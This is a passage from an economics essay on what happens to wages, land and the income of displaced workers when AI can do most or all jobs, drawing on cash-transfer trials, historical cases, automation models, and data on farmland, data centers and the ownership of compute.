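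This probably has several causes. Recipients kept the $1,000 a month after accepting a job, so a job added as much to their income as it would have without the cash. The cash could improve their bargaining position only by making them less desperate or more patient. It was also too little for most people to live on, and would end after three years. And recipients were such a small part of the labor market that an employer could easily hire someone else at the old wage.

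*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 30 randomized American trials. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, which include the OpenResearch study, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, consistent with the finding that people work less. Across all 30 trials, cash raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 points, but individual results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Half of the trials gave cash to 151 people or fewer, and more than a third of participants typically dropped out. The larger trials are more reliable, although even these took place during the pandemic or soon afterwards, when the labor market was unusual.

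In one experiment in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. The total equaled over 15 percent of local output, enough that it could affect the local economy. Egger and colleagues (2022) found that nearby households that received nothing also became better off, while prices barely rose. Recipients spent much of the money locally, which brought their neighbors more business. People can therefore gain from other people's cash even if nobody uses it to refuse a job.

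GiveDirectly later began a longer experiment in 295 villages. In some of them, every adult received about 75 cents a day, either for two years or with a promise of twelve. Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that people worked about as much as before, but did less work for wages and more in their own businesses. The Americans in the OpenResearch study, by contrast, became more interested in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to start one. A small sum buys more in a Kenyan village, where a person can open a market stall with little money.

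### When does leaving raise other people's pay?

The number of people who can leave at once probably explains much of the difference between these results. Indian landowners could not easily replace workers who left, because workers across the whole district had somewhere else to go. An American employer who lost one recipient of the OpenResearch payments could hire someone who wasn't receiving them. A national basic income might therefore affect wages in ways that a trial with 1,000 scattered recipients cannot detect. If many people worked less, employers would have to compete for the workers who remained. The effect could still be small if most people kept working about as much as before.

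To raise pay, an alternative also has to be good enough for people to take it. A day of public work in India could replace a day of farm work, so a landowner who offered less than the public work paid would lose workers. Few Austrians with a decent job would quit to live on benefits, which could not replace a salary for long.

For people who leave employment entirely, the effect on wages matters less. The Cherokee freedpeople who stopped sharecropping lived on what they grew, and the Kenyans who started businesses lived partly on what they sold. They could be better off even if their former employers never raised anyone's pay.

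In all these studies, employers still needed workers. The landowner in the example raised pay to 14 because each worker added 20. If machines replaced the workers, all fourteen could still earn 14 in the public program as long as the government kept paying for it, but their ability to leave would no longer raise private wages.

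## What happens to wages when machines can do every job?

Two centuries ago, the economist David Ricardo considered an economy in which employers need no workers. He had long believed that labor-saving machinery benefited everyone, apart from some temporary disruption. In March 1820, he was still telling the economist J. R. McCulloch that machines would not reduce the demand for labor, as Ishii recounts in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2018). A year later, in a new chapter for the third edition of *Principles of Political Economy*, Ricardo announced "a considerable change" of opinion.

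McCulloch was dismayed and argued that machines made goods cheaper, so people would buy more of them or spend the savings on something else, and displaced workers would soon find jobs making those goods. The two debated the case of a cotton manufacturer who replaces all the workers with a machine that never wears out. The machine makes 10,000 yards of cloth instead of 100,000, but the owner can earn as much as before because there are no wages to pay. In a letter of June 30, 1821 (*The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*), Ricardo replied that part of the demand for goods had come from the workers' wages, so demand would shrink along with output. He added that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour", and only people who could "buy or hire a machine" would have any right to consume.

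Henry George, an American writer on land and poverty, also imagined the end of labor in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). His example in the chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth* starts with the worst land in use, which is rent-free and yields 20 for a certain amount of work and equipment. Workers and investors then get 20 on better land too, and its owner keeps the rest. If an invention saves a tenth of the effort, land that used to yield 18 now yields 20. People who need work move onto it, so workers and investors still get 20, while rents rise on all the better land.

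George conceded that workers and investors would keep part of the gain if there was enough land of middling quality to employ everyone. But if inventions continued until production needed no labor, "rent would take everything", and anyone without land would depend on landowners' charity.

Ricardo's machine owners and George's landowners cannot both receive all the income, and how it is divided depends on what stays scarce. If anyone can cheaply build another machine, competition lowers what each machine earns, and more of the income goes to the owners of land, energy and other things that are hard to make more of.

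### How handloom weavers lost their pay

Ricardo changed his position while British weavers' skill was losing its value. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think automation in the textile industry probably prompted the change. Earlier machines had taken over spinning, and the cheap yarn had created plenty of work for people who wove by hand at home. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) reports that these weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers in 1806 but 25 percent less by 1820. Their average pay had dropped from 240 pence a week to less than 100, according to The Wire's *What Happens to the Weavers*. Adjusted for prices, it fell to about a quarter of its peak and kept falling.

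Power looms were still fairly rare in 1820, so a glut of weavers and the slump after the wars with France probably explain much of the early decline in handloom wages. But the looms made a recovery impossible, because even skilled weavers could not charge more than it cost to make the same cloth by machine, and the factories offered few new jobs. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. Hundreds of thousands of people went on weaving by hand even though they had lost most of their pay.

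A weaver's children could at least learn another trade. Under full automation, every trade would be in the weavers' position.

### How the cost of compute limits wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn if AI could do any kind of work with enough compute, including physical work through the machines it controls. The model also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit, while the number of workers does not.

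Some work is essential to growth, such as producing energy, growing food and moving goods. If only people did this work, it would become scarcer as the rest of the economy expanded, and their pay would rise until compute was cheaper and firms automated the work. Other work is optional, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and design. Some of these jobs might still be done only by people, but only because they would work for less than the compute would cost.

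In the long run, nobody can earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If all work is essential, workers earn exactly that much, and total output is:

output = A(Q + C)

Q is the amount of compute in the economy, C is the additional compute it would take to do everything people do, and A is what one unit of compute adds to output. Suppose A is 1 and there are 100 workers, each with a job that would take 50 units of compute, so C is 5,000. When Q is also 5,000, output is 10,000 and workers get half. When Q reaches 495,000, output is 500,000 and workers still get 5,000, which is 1 percent of the total. As Q keeps growing, the labor share approaches zero even though nobody's pay falls. Nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, which is why Restrepo raises the possibility of treating compute as a public resource.

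Wages stay above zero because compute is scarce, and each person who works frees some of it for another use. But human work would be a tiny part of the total. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure, eight billion brains would perform fewer than 10²⁸. The estimate for computers is very speculative, but the labor share would become negligible long before computers approached it.

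Wages could reach this point smoothly or abruptly. If compute is the main constraint, firms automate the last task a worker can do only after the worker's pay has risen to the cost of the compute, so pay doesn't fall suddenly. If the main constraint is knowing how to automate a task, people whose skills AI lacks can earn a large premium until AI acquires those skills. If someone earns 200 for work that would take compute worth 50, their pay then drops to 50 at once.

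### The argument from a no-AI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up below their level before AI, because people could set up a no-AI zone and produce as they did before.

Suppose there are one million workers, and each earned 50 before AI. If 10,000 of them, with a typical mix of skills, go back to working in the old way, they produce 500,000. The rest of the economy loses what they were adding to its output, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they were earning only 40 each, the rest of the economy loses 400,000, so the move raises total output by 100,000. But Restrepo assumes that competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so no such gain can exist. The group must therefore earn at least 50 each on average.

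Nobody has to move to the no-AI zone for this to work. If typical workers earned 40, an employer could hire them for 41, have them work in the old way and make a profit. Other employers would do the same until pay reached 50. In bargaining theory terms, the zone is an outside option worth as much as the pre-AI baseline.

The proof covers only total pay, so a surgeon's pay could fall by half if other people's pay rose enough to make up for it. The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo points out that the argument fails if production needs another scarce input, because the zone has to compete with the AI economy for that input.

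Restrepo gives two reasons not to worry too much about this. AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and even if it didn't, total income from everything except compute would still rise. The proof is the same, except that the group also takes its share of the land into the zone. The group can then produce as much as before, so the AI economy must be paying at least that much in wages and rent combined.

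### When the zone has to pay for land

Suppose 100 people farm 100 hectares without AI and produce 200 units. Companies then offer 3 units per hectare to use the land for automated farms or data centers. If the farmers own the land, they can rent it out for 300 units and live better than before without working. If someone else owns it, the farmers must pay 300 units in rent to produce 200, so the no-AI zone would run at a loss.

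Those without land could rent less of it and farm it more intensively, but they would still be much poorer. Suppose that 10 percent more land raises output by about 4 percent. Then, before AI, workers earned 120 of the 200 units from their labor, and the other 80 went to rent. At the new rent, the best that people without land can do is crowd onto 11 hectares, where they produce 83 units and pay 33 to the owner, leaving them 50.

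| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings from labor | 120 | 50 |
| Total rent | 80 | 300 |
| Labor and rent combined | 200 | 350 |
| Income of a worker who owns one hectare | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Income of a worker with no land | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Restrepo argues that AI cannot make people collectively worse off because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This holds in the example, where wages and rent together rise from 200 to 350. But many people own their labor but no land, and in the example such workers lose more than half their income. They lose for much the same reason as in Weitzman's model of enclosure, although here the land may have been private all along.

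### Why wages could rise for years and then collapse

Automation can raise wages while it lowers the labor share. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share. When machines take over more work, the share falls but output can rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the wage is highest at a labor share between zero and one that depends on capital per worker.

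In a common textbook formula, output per worker is 100^(1 − s) when each worker has 100 units of capital and s is the labor share. The wage is s times that output. Lowering the labor share from 60 to 20 percent roughly doubles the wage, from 3.8 to 8.0. Lowering it further to 5 percent reduces the wage to 4.0, and at 1 percent the wage is less than 1.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that AI's effect on wages depends on how easily it can replace people. With the paper's parameter values, AI raises wages while shifting income toward capital. If AI is a perfect substitute for labor, wages fall, although output per worker still grows. Rising wages during partial automation are therefore weak evidence about what will happen once machines can do every job.

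*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines approach AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can. Production needs many different tasks, and machines take over the simplest ones first. This raises wages at first, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Unless people save and build enough new machines to keep labor scarce, wages fall until a worker earns no more than it costs to use a machine for the same job.

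Wages can fall suddenly. In one example with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent. Korinek and Suh also simulated four scenarios over time.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
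| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything in 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything in 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The collapse is consistent with Restrepo's proof, even though these scenarios include no scarce land, because the two analyses use different starting points. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute and no other machines. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines already do about 61 percent of tasks at the start, which has made human work more valuable. With the values in the simulations, workers earn about 1.4 each at the start and 0.5 after the collapse.

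A no-AI zone would not protect workers who own no capital, because they would have to rent the old equipment. Each worker could still produce about 2.1 in the old way, but only with 4.6 units of capital. Once machines can do any job, each unit of capital earns 0.5, about three times as much as before, so renting the equipment would cost 2.3, more than the worker could produce with it. Workers who owned the equipment would be better off than before AI, because they could rent it out for 2.3 and earn another 0.5 from their labor.

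*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines the final period before full automation. In its main example, workers' share of output shrinks toward zero as AI takes over tasks that once required people. Total wages fall unless output grows at least as fast as this share shrinks. The loss can come from fewer jobs, lower pay in the remaining jobs, or both.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can grow again after a collapse if AI also speeds up research, because better technology raises what both people and machines produce. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, even when machines could do everything, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could provide.

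### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

The outlook for wages is worse if production needs an input that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh add such an input to their model and assume that its owners receive 10 percent of income. Wages in the business-as-usual scenario then peak after about ten years, even though machines never become able to do everything. As machines multiply, there is less land for each one, so another machine or worker adds less to output.

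Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, extends this argument by treating AI as an enormous increase in the supply of labor. If labor, equipment and land all doubled, wages would stay the same, but land is fixed. If landowners receive 10 percent of income, and labor (including AI) and equipment both grow a thousandfold, Barnett's formula implies that wages fall by half. If labor and equipment grow a millionfold, wages fall by three quarters.

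Better technology pushes wages up. In the thousandfold case, doubling productivity would restore the old wage. Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years after AI can do every job. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the shortage of land and energy would start to pull wages down.

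Wages could also crash much sooner if AI multiplied faster than the factories, roads and railways it needed. Barnett notes that the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railroad network would be a huge undertaking. But AI might help build such things faster, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

In a world without AI, hunger eventually limits how far wages can fall. If people cannot live on their pay, the workforce shrinks and employers have to pay more. AI can keep working at a wage no human could live on, as long as that wage covers the cost of running it. AI could also push up the price of food by competing for land, so a wage that once fed a family might become too low to live on without falling.

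Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These numbers come from Barnett's judgment of how fast technology will improve and when scarcity will begin to matter, not from the model. The prediction that wages will fall is more reliable than the dates. It is a prediction about wages, not living standards, because people could live well on investments, public benefits or charity. But Barnett warns that they could also lose their property through expropriation or revolution.

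Restrepo and Barnett mainly disagree about how long AI can keep land and energy plentiful. If AI can do so for centuries, Restrepo's optimism about total wages may be justified for that long. If data center operators soon outbid people for power and land, the problem Barnett describes could arise while technology is still improving quickly.

### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

Some economists expect people to keep well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage, a principle Ricardo made famous. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Each should specialize in the work for which it gives up the least.

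Suppose a unit of compute can produce 100 designs or 10 meals a day, while a person can produce 1 design or 2 meals. Using compute to make 2 meals means giving up 20 designs, so it is worth paying a person up to 20 designs a day to cook, even though the compute can make five times as many meals.

The economist Noah Smith argued in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that compute will always be limited, so its owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people. This fits Restrepo's result that workers earn the value of the compute they save. But Restrepo adds that comparative advantage does not mean any job will be done only by people. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may still have to make some of the good the small one specializes in, because the small one cannot supply enough. AI would likewise do both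 design and cooking, and the compute needed to make a meal would set the meal's price.

Smith recognized an important exception. People need energy to stay alive, though they don't need compute. If AI needs the same energy, its owners could bid the price out of most people's reach. In the cooking example, suppose the food and energy that keep the cook alive for a day could instead power enough compute to make 30 designs. The cook has to pay 30 for that food and energy but earns only 20. Cooking still pays far better than designing, so comparative advantage holds, yet the cook cannot live on the wage. As Barnett points out, comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low.

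The usual trade example also assumes that a country keeps its own land and can still produce for itself if it refuses to trade. Comparative advantage implies that people who trade get at least their disagreement point, meaning what they would have without a deal, and that depends on what they own. A village with its own fields, tools and power supply could reject a bad offer and live as it did before AI, or sell some of its energy at the higher price, but a worker who owns none of these things could do neither.

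## Could displaced people support themselves apart from the automated economy?

A household that wanted to live without selling its labor would need more than fields, tools and a power supply. It would need water for crops, and in much of the western United States owning land does not automatically bring the right to draw from a nearby river. Someone would have to know how to save seed, store food through the winter and keep animals healthy. The household could not make its own insulin or antibiotics. Even if it grew all its food, it would need cash because governments collect taxes in money, as African farmers learned when colonial officials introduced hut taxes. If machines made nearby land more valuable, a property tax based on market prices would rise too. The household would also need courts and police to defend its claim to the land, and most Highland tenants lacked that protection.

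When millions of people lost their wages in recent crises in Russia, China and India, land helped feed many of them but rarely replaced what they had earned.

### How much land does a person need?

The world had about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland in 2023, according to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). This is 0.19 hectares per person, or just under half an acre, down from 0.24 in 2001. Permanent crops such as cocoa, coffee and oil palm occupy nearly 200 million of these hectares. Arable land, which excludes land under permanent crops, comes to 0.17 hectares per person, according to World Bank data reproduced in Trading Economics' *Arable Land (hectares Per Person)*.

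The amount of farmland needed to feed a person depends mostly on how much meat they eat. *Carrying Capacity of U.S. Agricultural Land* (Picardy, Wilkins and colleagues, 2016) simulated ten diets on American farmland and found that feeding one person for a year took between 0.13 and 1.08 hectares. The highest figure was for what Americans actually ate, according to the environmental magazine Ensia. Three vegetarian diets needed only 0.13 to 0.14 hectares. Much of the land used for the meat-heavy diets is pasture, so they should be compared with all the world's farmland, including pasture. That comes to 4.8 billion hectares, or about 0.59 per person.

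| Diet | Hectares needed per person | Hectares available per person | Share of the world it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 0.13 | 0.17 (arable land) | Everyone, with about 30% to spare |
| Current American | 1.08 | 0.59 (all farmland) | About 55% |

On the vegetarian figure, a family of four needs about half a hectare (1.3 acres). Irish families receiving famine relief could keep at most a quarter acre (0.10 hectares), too little to feed even one person.

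These requirements assume modern American yields, which depend on machinery, purchased seed and factory-made fertilizer. Scientists estimate that synthetic nitrogen fertilizer supports about half of the world's population. If a household without it harvested half as much per hectare, each person would need 0.26 hectares, and an equal share of the world's arable land would no longer be enough. Arable land per person also differs greatly between countries. The United States has about 0.45 hectares, India 0.11 and the United Kingdom 0.09.

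Land that can feed people will not necessarily make them well off. FAO values the world's farm output at almost $900 per hectare, so each person's equal share of all farmland would produce about $530 worth of crops and animals a year, or $1.50 a day, before the cost of seed, fuel or equipment. For most people in rich countries, that is far below their pre-AI baseline. Farmland could therefore provide a disagreement point that keeps people alive, but regaining their old standard of living would also take factories, hospitals and power plants.

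### Russian garden plots in the 1990s

By the end of 1998, the average money income of Russian households had fallen by two thirds in eight years. Employment was down by about a quarter, and only one employee in four was receiving full wages on time. Yet in 1994, 58 percent of households had a plot of land, including more than a fifth of those in Moscow. The authorities had given many city residents plots in the late 1980s, when the shops were often empty.

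Clarke, Varshavskaya and colleagues found in *The Myth of the Urban Peasant* (2000) that urban Russian families grew only 8 percent of their food by value in 1998, compared with about 40 percent for rural families. Families in Moscow and St. Petersburg grew almost none. The researchers used official statistics and their own survey of households in four cities to test the belief, widespread among journalists and officials, that city dwellers were surviving on what they grew.

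The average household with an urban plot spent 860 hours a year on it, equal to about five months of full-time work, and nine out of ten households had to travel to get there. Clarke and colleagues estimated that, after expenses, households gained 125 rubles per person, or about $20, a year. Even in the two cities with the best returns, a year's gardening was worth about as much as one day's pay from a second job. Most families grew potatoes, cabbage, carrots and onions, which were cheap to buy, and still had to pay for bread, meat and milk. Families with a plot spent as much on food as families without one.

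The poorest households were the least likely to grow their own vegetables. Most gardeners paid to use the land, on average nearly 200 rubles a year, as much as a month's income per person in the poorest families. Tools, seed, fertilizer and transport cost more. Families with a car or motorcycle were about twice as likely to grow food as those without. Clarke and colleagues concluded that gardening was mainly a leisure activity for people who were already fairly secure.

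Southworth (2006), in *The Dacha debate*, disputed Clarke and colleagues' claim that gardening was leisure. Clarke and colleagues had compared different households at one time, while Southworth followed urban households from 1994 to 2003 and found that they turned to gardening after their finances became uncertain. Southworth also estimated that the harvests were profitable. Following the same households is the better way to find out why people start gardening, so Clarke and colleagues probably went too far. But a family can take up gardening because it is worried about money and still get little from it, and the very poorest may be unable to start.

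Southworth also found that in regions with more garden land, a smaller share of working-age people had or wanted jobs. Gardens may have let some people do without a job, or people may have gardened more where jobs were scarce.

In the countryside, plots mattered much more. *Household Income and the Role of Household Plots in Rural Russia* (2006) found that between 2000 and 2003 plots were essential to the subsistence of poor families and gave richer ones extra income. But these families relied on the large farms around them, much as English cottagers had relied on the village bull. In the 1990s, private plots produced half of Russia's meat, milk and wool on only 2 percent of its pasture. This was possible because nearly all the animals grazed on state and collective farmland and ate fodder from those farms.

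The belief that people could live off their gardens also affected policy. Under a World Bank loan announced in 1997, the Russian government tested new welfare rules, some of which could disqualify a household for having access to land. A family could lose help because of a plot that brought in about $20 a year per member.

### Chinese migrants in 2008 and 2009

When the global financial crisis cut demand for Chinese exports, coastal factories laid off workers from the countryside. China had about 130 million rural migrant workers at the time, according to Beijing Review (2009). Chen Xiwen, a senior rural policy official, estimated that 20 million had lost their jobs or gone home without work, according to *Officials early response to unemployment and social unrest* from the CECC, a US government commission.

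Most displaced workers in China's cities had some land to go back to. Village collectives own the farmland and assign it to households on long contracts, and a family usually kept its share while some members worked in the city. The household could not sell this land, even in a bad year, so it could not lose it to a lender either. Displaced workers therefore had a place to live and something to eat.

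They had far less than their old pay. Beijing Review reported that wages made up about 40 percent of rural households' net income. A household that depended on one migrant's earnings could lose far more than that. In 2008, rural income averaged 4,761 yuan per person, less than a third of the urban average of 15,781. Local governments had taken some families' land for development, leaving those families with less to fall back on. Young people born after their village last divided its fields also had less to fall back on.

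The land also did not have to support people for long. The government began a huge stimulus program in November 2008, and factories were soon hiring again. A survey of rural households by Huang, Rozelle and colleagues found that by August 2009 less than 2 percent of the rural labor force was out of work because of the crisis. Village land worked well as insurance for a few months, but that is weak evidence about whether it could support the same people permanently.

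### India's return migration in 2020

On March 24, 2020, India's government announced a nationwide lockdown with four hours' notice. Millions of migrant workers lost their jobs in the cities and went home, some on foot. Researchers working with the governments of Bihar and Chhattisgarh, two of the poorest states, then interviewed thousands of them by telephone for more than a year.

*Indian Female Migrants Face Greater Barriers to Post-Covid Recovery than Males* (Allard, Jagnani and colleagues, 2022) reports that in July 2020, after the national lockdown had ended, the returned migrants were earning about 17 percent of their previous income. By January 2021, men who had gone back to the cities earned about as much as before, while men still in their villages earned 23 percent of their previous income. Some of this gap may be because men with better job prospects were able to leave first.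 These figures count only earnings, so they exclude food that families grew for themselves.

But many families were not growing enough food. In May 2020, 46 percent of the migrants said they had eaten less than normal in the past week, as Pande, Troyer Moore and colleagues (2022) report in *Over a year after India's nationwide lockdown, former migrants in rural areas*. The following February, a third had recently borrowed money or mortgaged something they owned. India's public works program, which had raised private wages in Andhra Pradesh, reached few of them. Only 54 percent lived in a family with the card needed to apply, and 4 percent had worked for the government in the past month.

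Farming in India absorbed people who had nowhere else to work. The number of agricultural workers rose 26 percent, from 199 million in 2018–19 to 251 million in 2020–21, according to Chand (2022), in *Changes in Labour force and Employment in Rural and Urban India*. Chand's growth rates imply that farm output rose only about 9 percent over the same two years, so output per worker fell by roughly 14 percent, as the models of open land predict when more people work the same fields. The fall may overstate the loss to those already farming, because about 70 percent of the additional workers were women, many of whom helped on a family farm without pay and may have worked few hours. As the economy recovered, agriculture's share of the workforce fell back from 46.5 percent to 43 percent by 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *India's Labour Market Sees Structural Shift from Agriculture*.

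Many migrants probably had no farm. Bharti, Blakeslee and Malik (2026), in *Land Inequality in India*, used ownership records from 270,000 villages and found that 46 percent of households were landless. Landlessness was higher in villages with more members of the Scheduled Castes, the groups at the bottom of the caste system. More than 85 percent of the migrants in Allard and colleagues' survey belonged to these or other disadvantaged groups. For someone without land, going home meant living with relatives and looking for work on other people's fields, alongside other returning migrants.

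In all three countries the rest of the economy was still there, and most people returned to paid work when they could. Under full automation, hiring would not recover.

### Who owns the land?

The most common global figures on land concentration describe farms, not owners. About 85 percent of the world's 570 million farms are smaller than two hectares, and they cover 9 percent of the farmland, according to FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025). Farms larger than 1,000 hectares make up 0.1 percent of all farms and cover half of the farmland. Many of the largest are ranches on dry grassland, where a hectare produces very little. In Africa and Asia, medium-sized farms cover about half of the farmland.

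Estimates of the share of farmland held by farms under two hectares have fallen quickly. Thin Ink's *Who Owns The Farmland?* lists 24 percent from a 2018 study, 12 percent from a 2021 study, and a latest figure of 9 percent. Small farms can't have lost more than half of their land in seven years without anyone noticing, so most of the drop must come from differences in data and methods.

Farm size is also a poor measure of who owns the land, because a farmer may rent fields from a dozen owners and a landlord may divide an estate among a hundred tenants. A 2014 US government survey found that farmers rented 39 percent of the farmland they worked, mostly from people who did not farm. Farm statistics omit people who have neither a farm nor land.

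In India, measured land inequality depends heavily on whether landless households are counted. Bharti and colleagues found a moderate average village Gini coefficient of 0.46 among households that own land, but 0.71 when they included landless households. If 46 percent of households own no land, and the coefficient among the other 54 percent is 0.46, the overall coefficient is 0.46 + (0.54 × 0.46), or about 0.71. Most of the land inequality in Indian villages is therefore between people who own land and people who don't, the difference that matters most to someone who wants to live independently.

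Ownership in Britain is much more concentrated. *Who Owns Scotland 2025* (Wightman, 2026) reports that 408 landowners hold half of Scotland's privately owned rural land, down from 440 in 2012. In 1874, 118 people owned half of all rural land in Scotland. The recent figures exclude land owned by public bodies and others, now 17 percent of the rural total, but the comparison suggests that ownership spread out very slowly for more than a century. Wightman finds that ownership started to become more concentrated again at some point after 2005, because existing owners have been buying more. The campaigning magazine *The Land* (2009) said that 40,000 people, or 0.06 percent of the population, owned nearly half of Britain. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that about 25,000 landowners, many of them companies, held half of England. These totals are rough, because the public land register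 was long incomplete and companies and trusts can hide who benefits from a property.

In the United States, the federal government owns a little over a quarter of the land, mostly in the West. The hundred largest private landowners hold about 40 million acres, or just under 2 percent of the country. Land ownership is far less concentrated than in Scotland, and farmland is still fairly cheap. American cropland sold for an average of $5,830 an acre in 2025, so the 1.3 acres that could feed a family of four on a vegetarian diet would cost about $7,600. Small plots usually cost more per acre, and local rules often forbid building a house on them, but many American families with savings could afford this much land today. They would need to buy it before their wages fell and before automation led other buyers to bid up the price.

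### Do data centers compete for land, power and water?

Data centers are the clearest case so far of AI using resources that households also need, but they take up little land. Meta's site in northeastern Louisiana, one of the largest under construction, covers 2,250 acres of former farmland. On the vegetarian figures, that land could feed about 7,000 people, but few sites are nearly that large.

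The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's total, and would use about 945 by 2030. In the United States, data centers' share of electricity use was already 4.4 percent in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which expected it to reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

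Powering data centers with solar energy would take little farmland. Supplying one gigawatt year-round takes roughly 10,000 hectares of solar panels. If solar farms supplied all the electricity data centers are expected to use in 2030, they would cover about 1.1 million hectares, an area equal to less than 0.1 percent of the world's cropland. They could also be built on some of the 4.15 billion hectares that FAO classes as deserts, built-up areas and other land that is neither farm nor forest.

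The worry about land therefore depends on electricity use growing for a long time. A thousandfold increase over 2024 would require about 470 million hectares, nearly a third of the area now under crops. At the rate the International Energy Agency projected, electricity use doubles about every five years, so a thousandfold increase would take about 50 years. AI that could build its own power plants and factories might reach that level much sooner, while more efficient chips or solar panels would reduce the area needed. Barnett's prediction that scarce land will eventually push wages down is consistent with AI using little land now.

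Data centers also use little of the nation's water. The Berkeley laboratory estimates that American data centers used about 17 billion gallons directly for cooling in 2023, less than the country's farmers withdraw for irrigation in four hours. The power plants that supplied them used about twelve times as much. A large data center can still cause trouble in a dry area if it draws on the same wells as its neighbors.

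There is some evidence that data centers raise prices, mainly for electricity. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The price it pays rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to existing and expected data centers, or about $140 for each person the grid serves, although businesses pay part of it.

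However, researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, retail electricity prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew faster. A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers can help pay for them while there is spare capacity. Once that capacity runs out, everyone has to pay for new plants and lines or bid against each other for the old ones. The PJM auction suggests that parts of the country have reached that point.

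Data centers raise land prices very locally. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them, developers have paid millions of dollars an acre, hundreds of times the average price of American cropland. No farmer could match that, but developers pay such prices only for sites with good power and fiber-optic connections. Most farmland has neither, and there is no good evidence that data centers have raised its price across whole regions.

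### Who owns the compute?

If nearly all income eventually went to the owners of compute, as in Restrepo's model, owning a share of the compute could support a person better than owning any field. A small number of companies now own most of it. Pilz and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI (2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest. About three quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain.

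People can own compute indirectly, by buying shares in these companies or through a pension fund. But share ownership is also very unequal. According to the Federal Reserve, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households own about half of the stock held by households, and the poorer half own about 1 percent.

Shares and land provide different kinds of independence. A shareholder who loses a job can live on dividends if the holding is large enough, without knowing how to farm. But shareholders have a claim on a company's profits and no right to use its machines themselves, so their income depends on managers choosing to pay dividends and governments enforcing the claim. A landowner can keep growing food even if companies fail, but also needs legal protection.

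### Could displaced people trade among themselves?

Some people argue that workers who lose their jobs to machines could keep working for one another. A displaced carpenter could still build a house for a displaced teacher, who could teach the carpenter's children. If the owners of AI do not need these workers, nobody loses anything when they leave, and the workers should be able to live about as well as before. This is the intuition behind Restrepo's no-AI zone.

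Two people can still trade with each other even if machines are more productive than both of them. If neither can afford to buy from the automated economy, each is better off exchanging work than doing nothing. But they also need things they can't make for one another, above all land, energy and raw materials. They have to own these already or sell something to outsiders to pay for them.

Suppose a community of 100 workers makes nearly everything it uses but has to buy ten tons of steel a year. Before AI, a ton of steel cost as much as ten wooden tables, so the community had to sell 100 tables, which two carpenters could make in a year. Then automated factories make tables so cheaply that a ton of steel costs as much as 100 of them. The community now has to sell 1,000 tables, which takes 20 carpenters, a fifth of its workforce. If AI made steel cheaper to the same degree, two carpenters would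 still be enough. The community loses when the things it buys become more expensive relative to what it can sell, and this is most likely for things that machines can't make more of, such as land.

Cheap goods create another problem. A member with some money from outside will want to buy a machine-made coat instead of a neighbor's more expensive one, which benefits the buyer but loses the neighbor a customer. When outside earnings run out, members can pay for such goods only by selling what they own, and outsiders are most likely to want their land.

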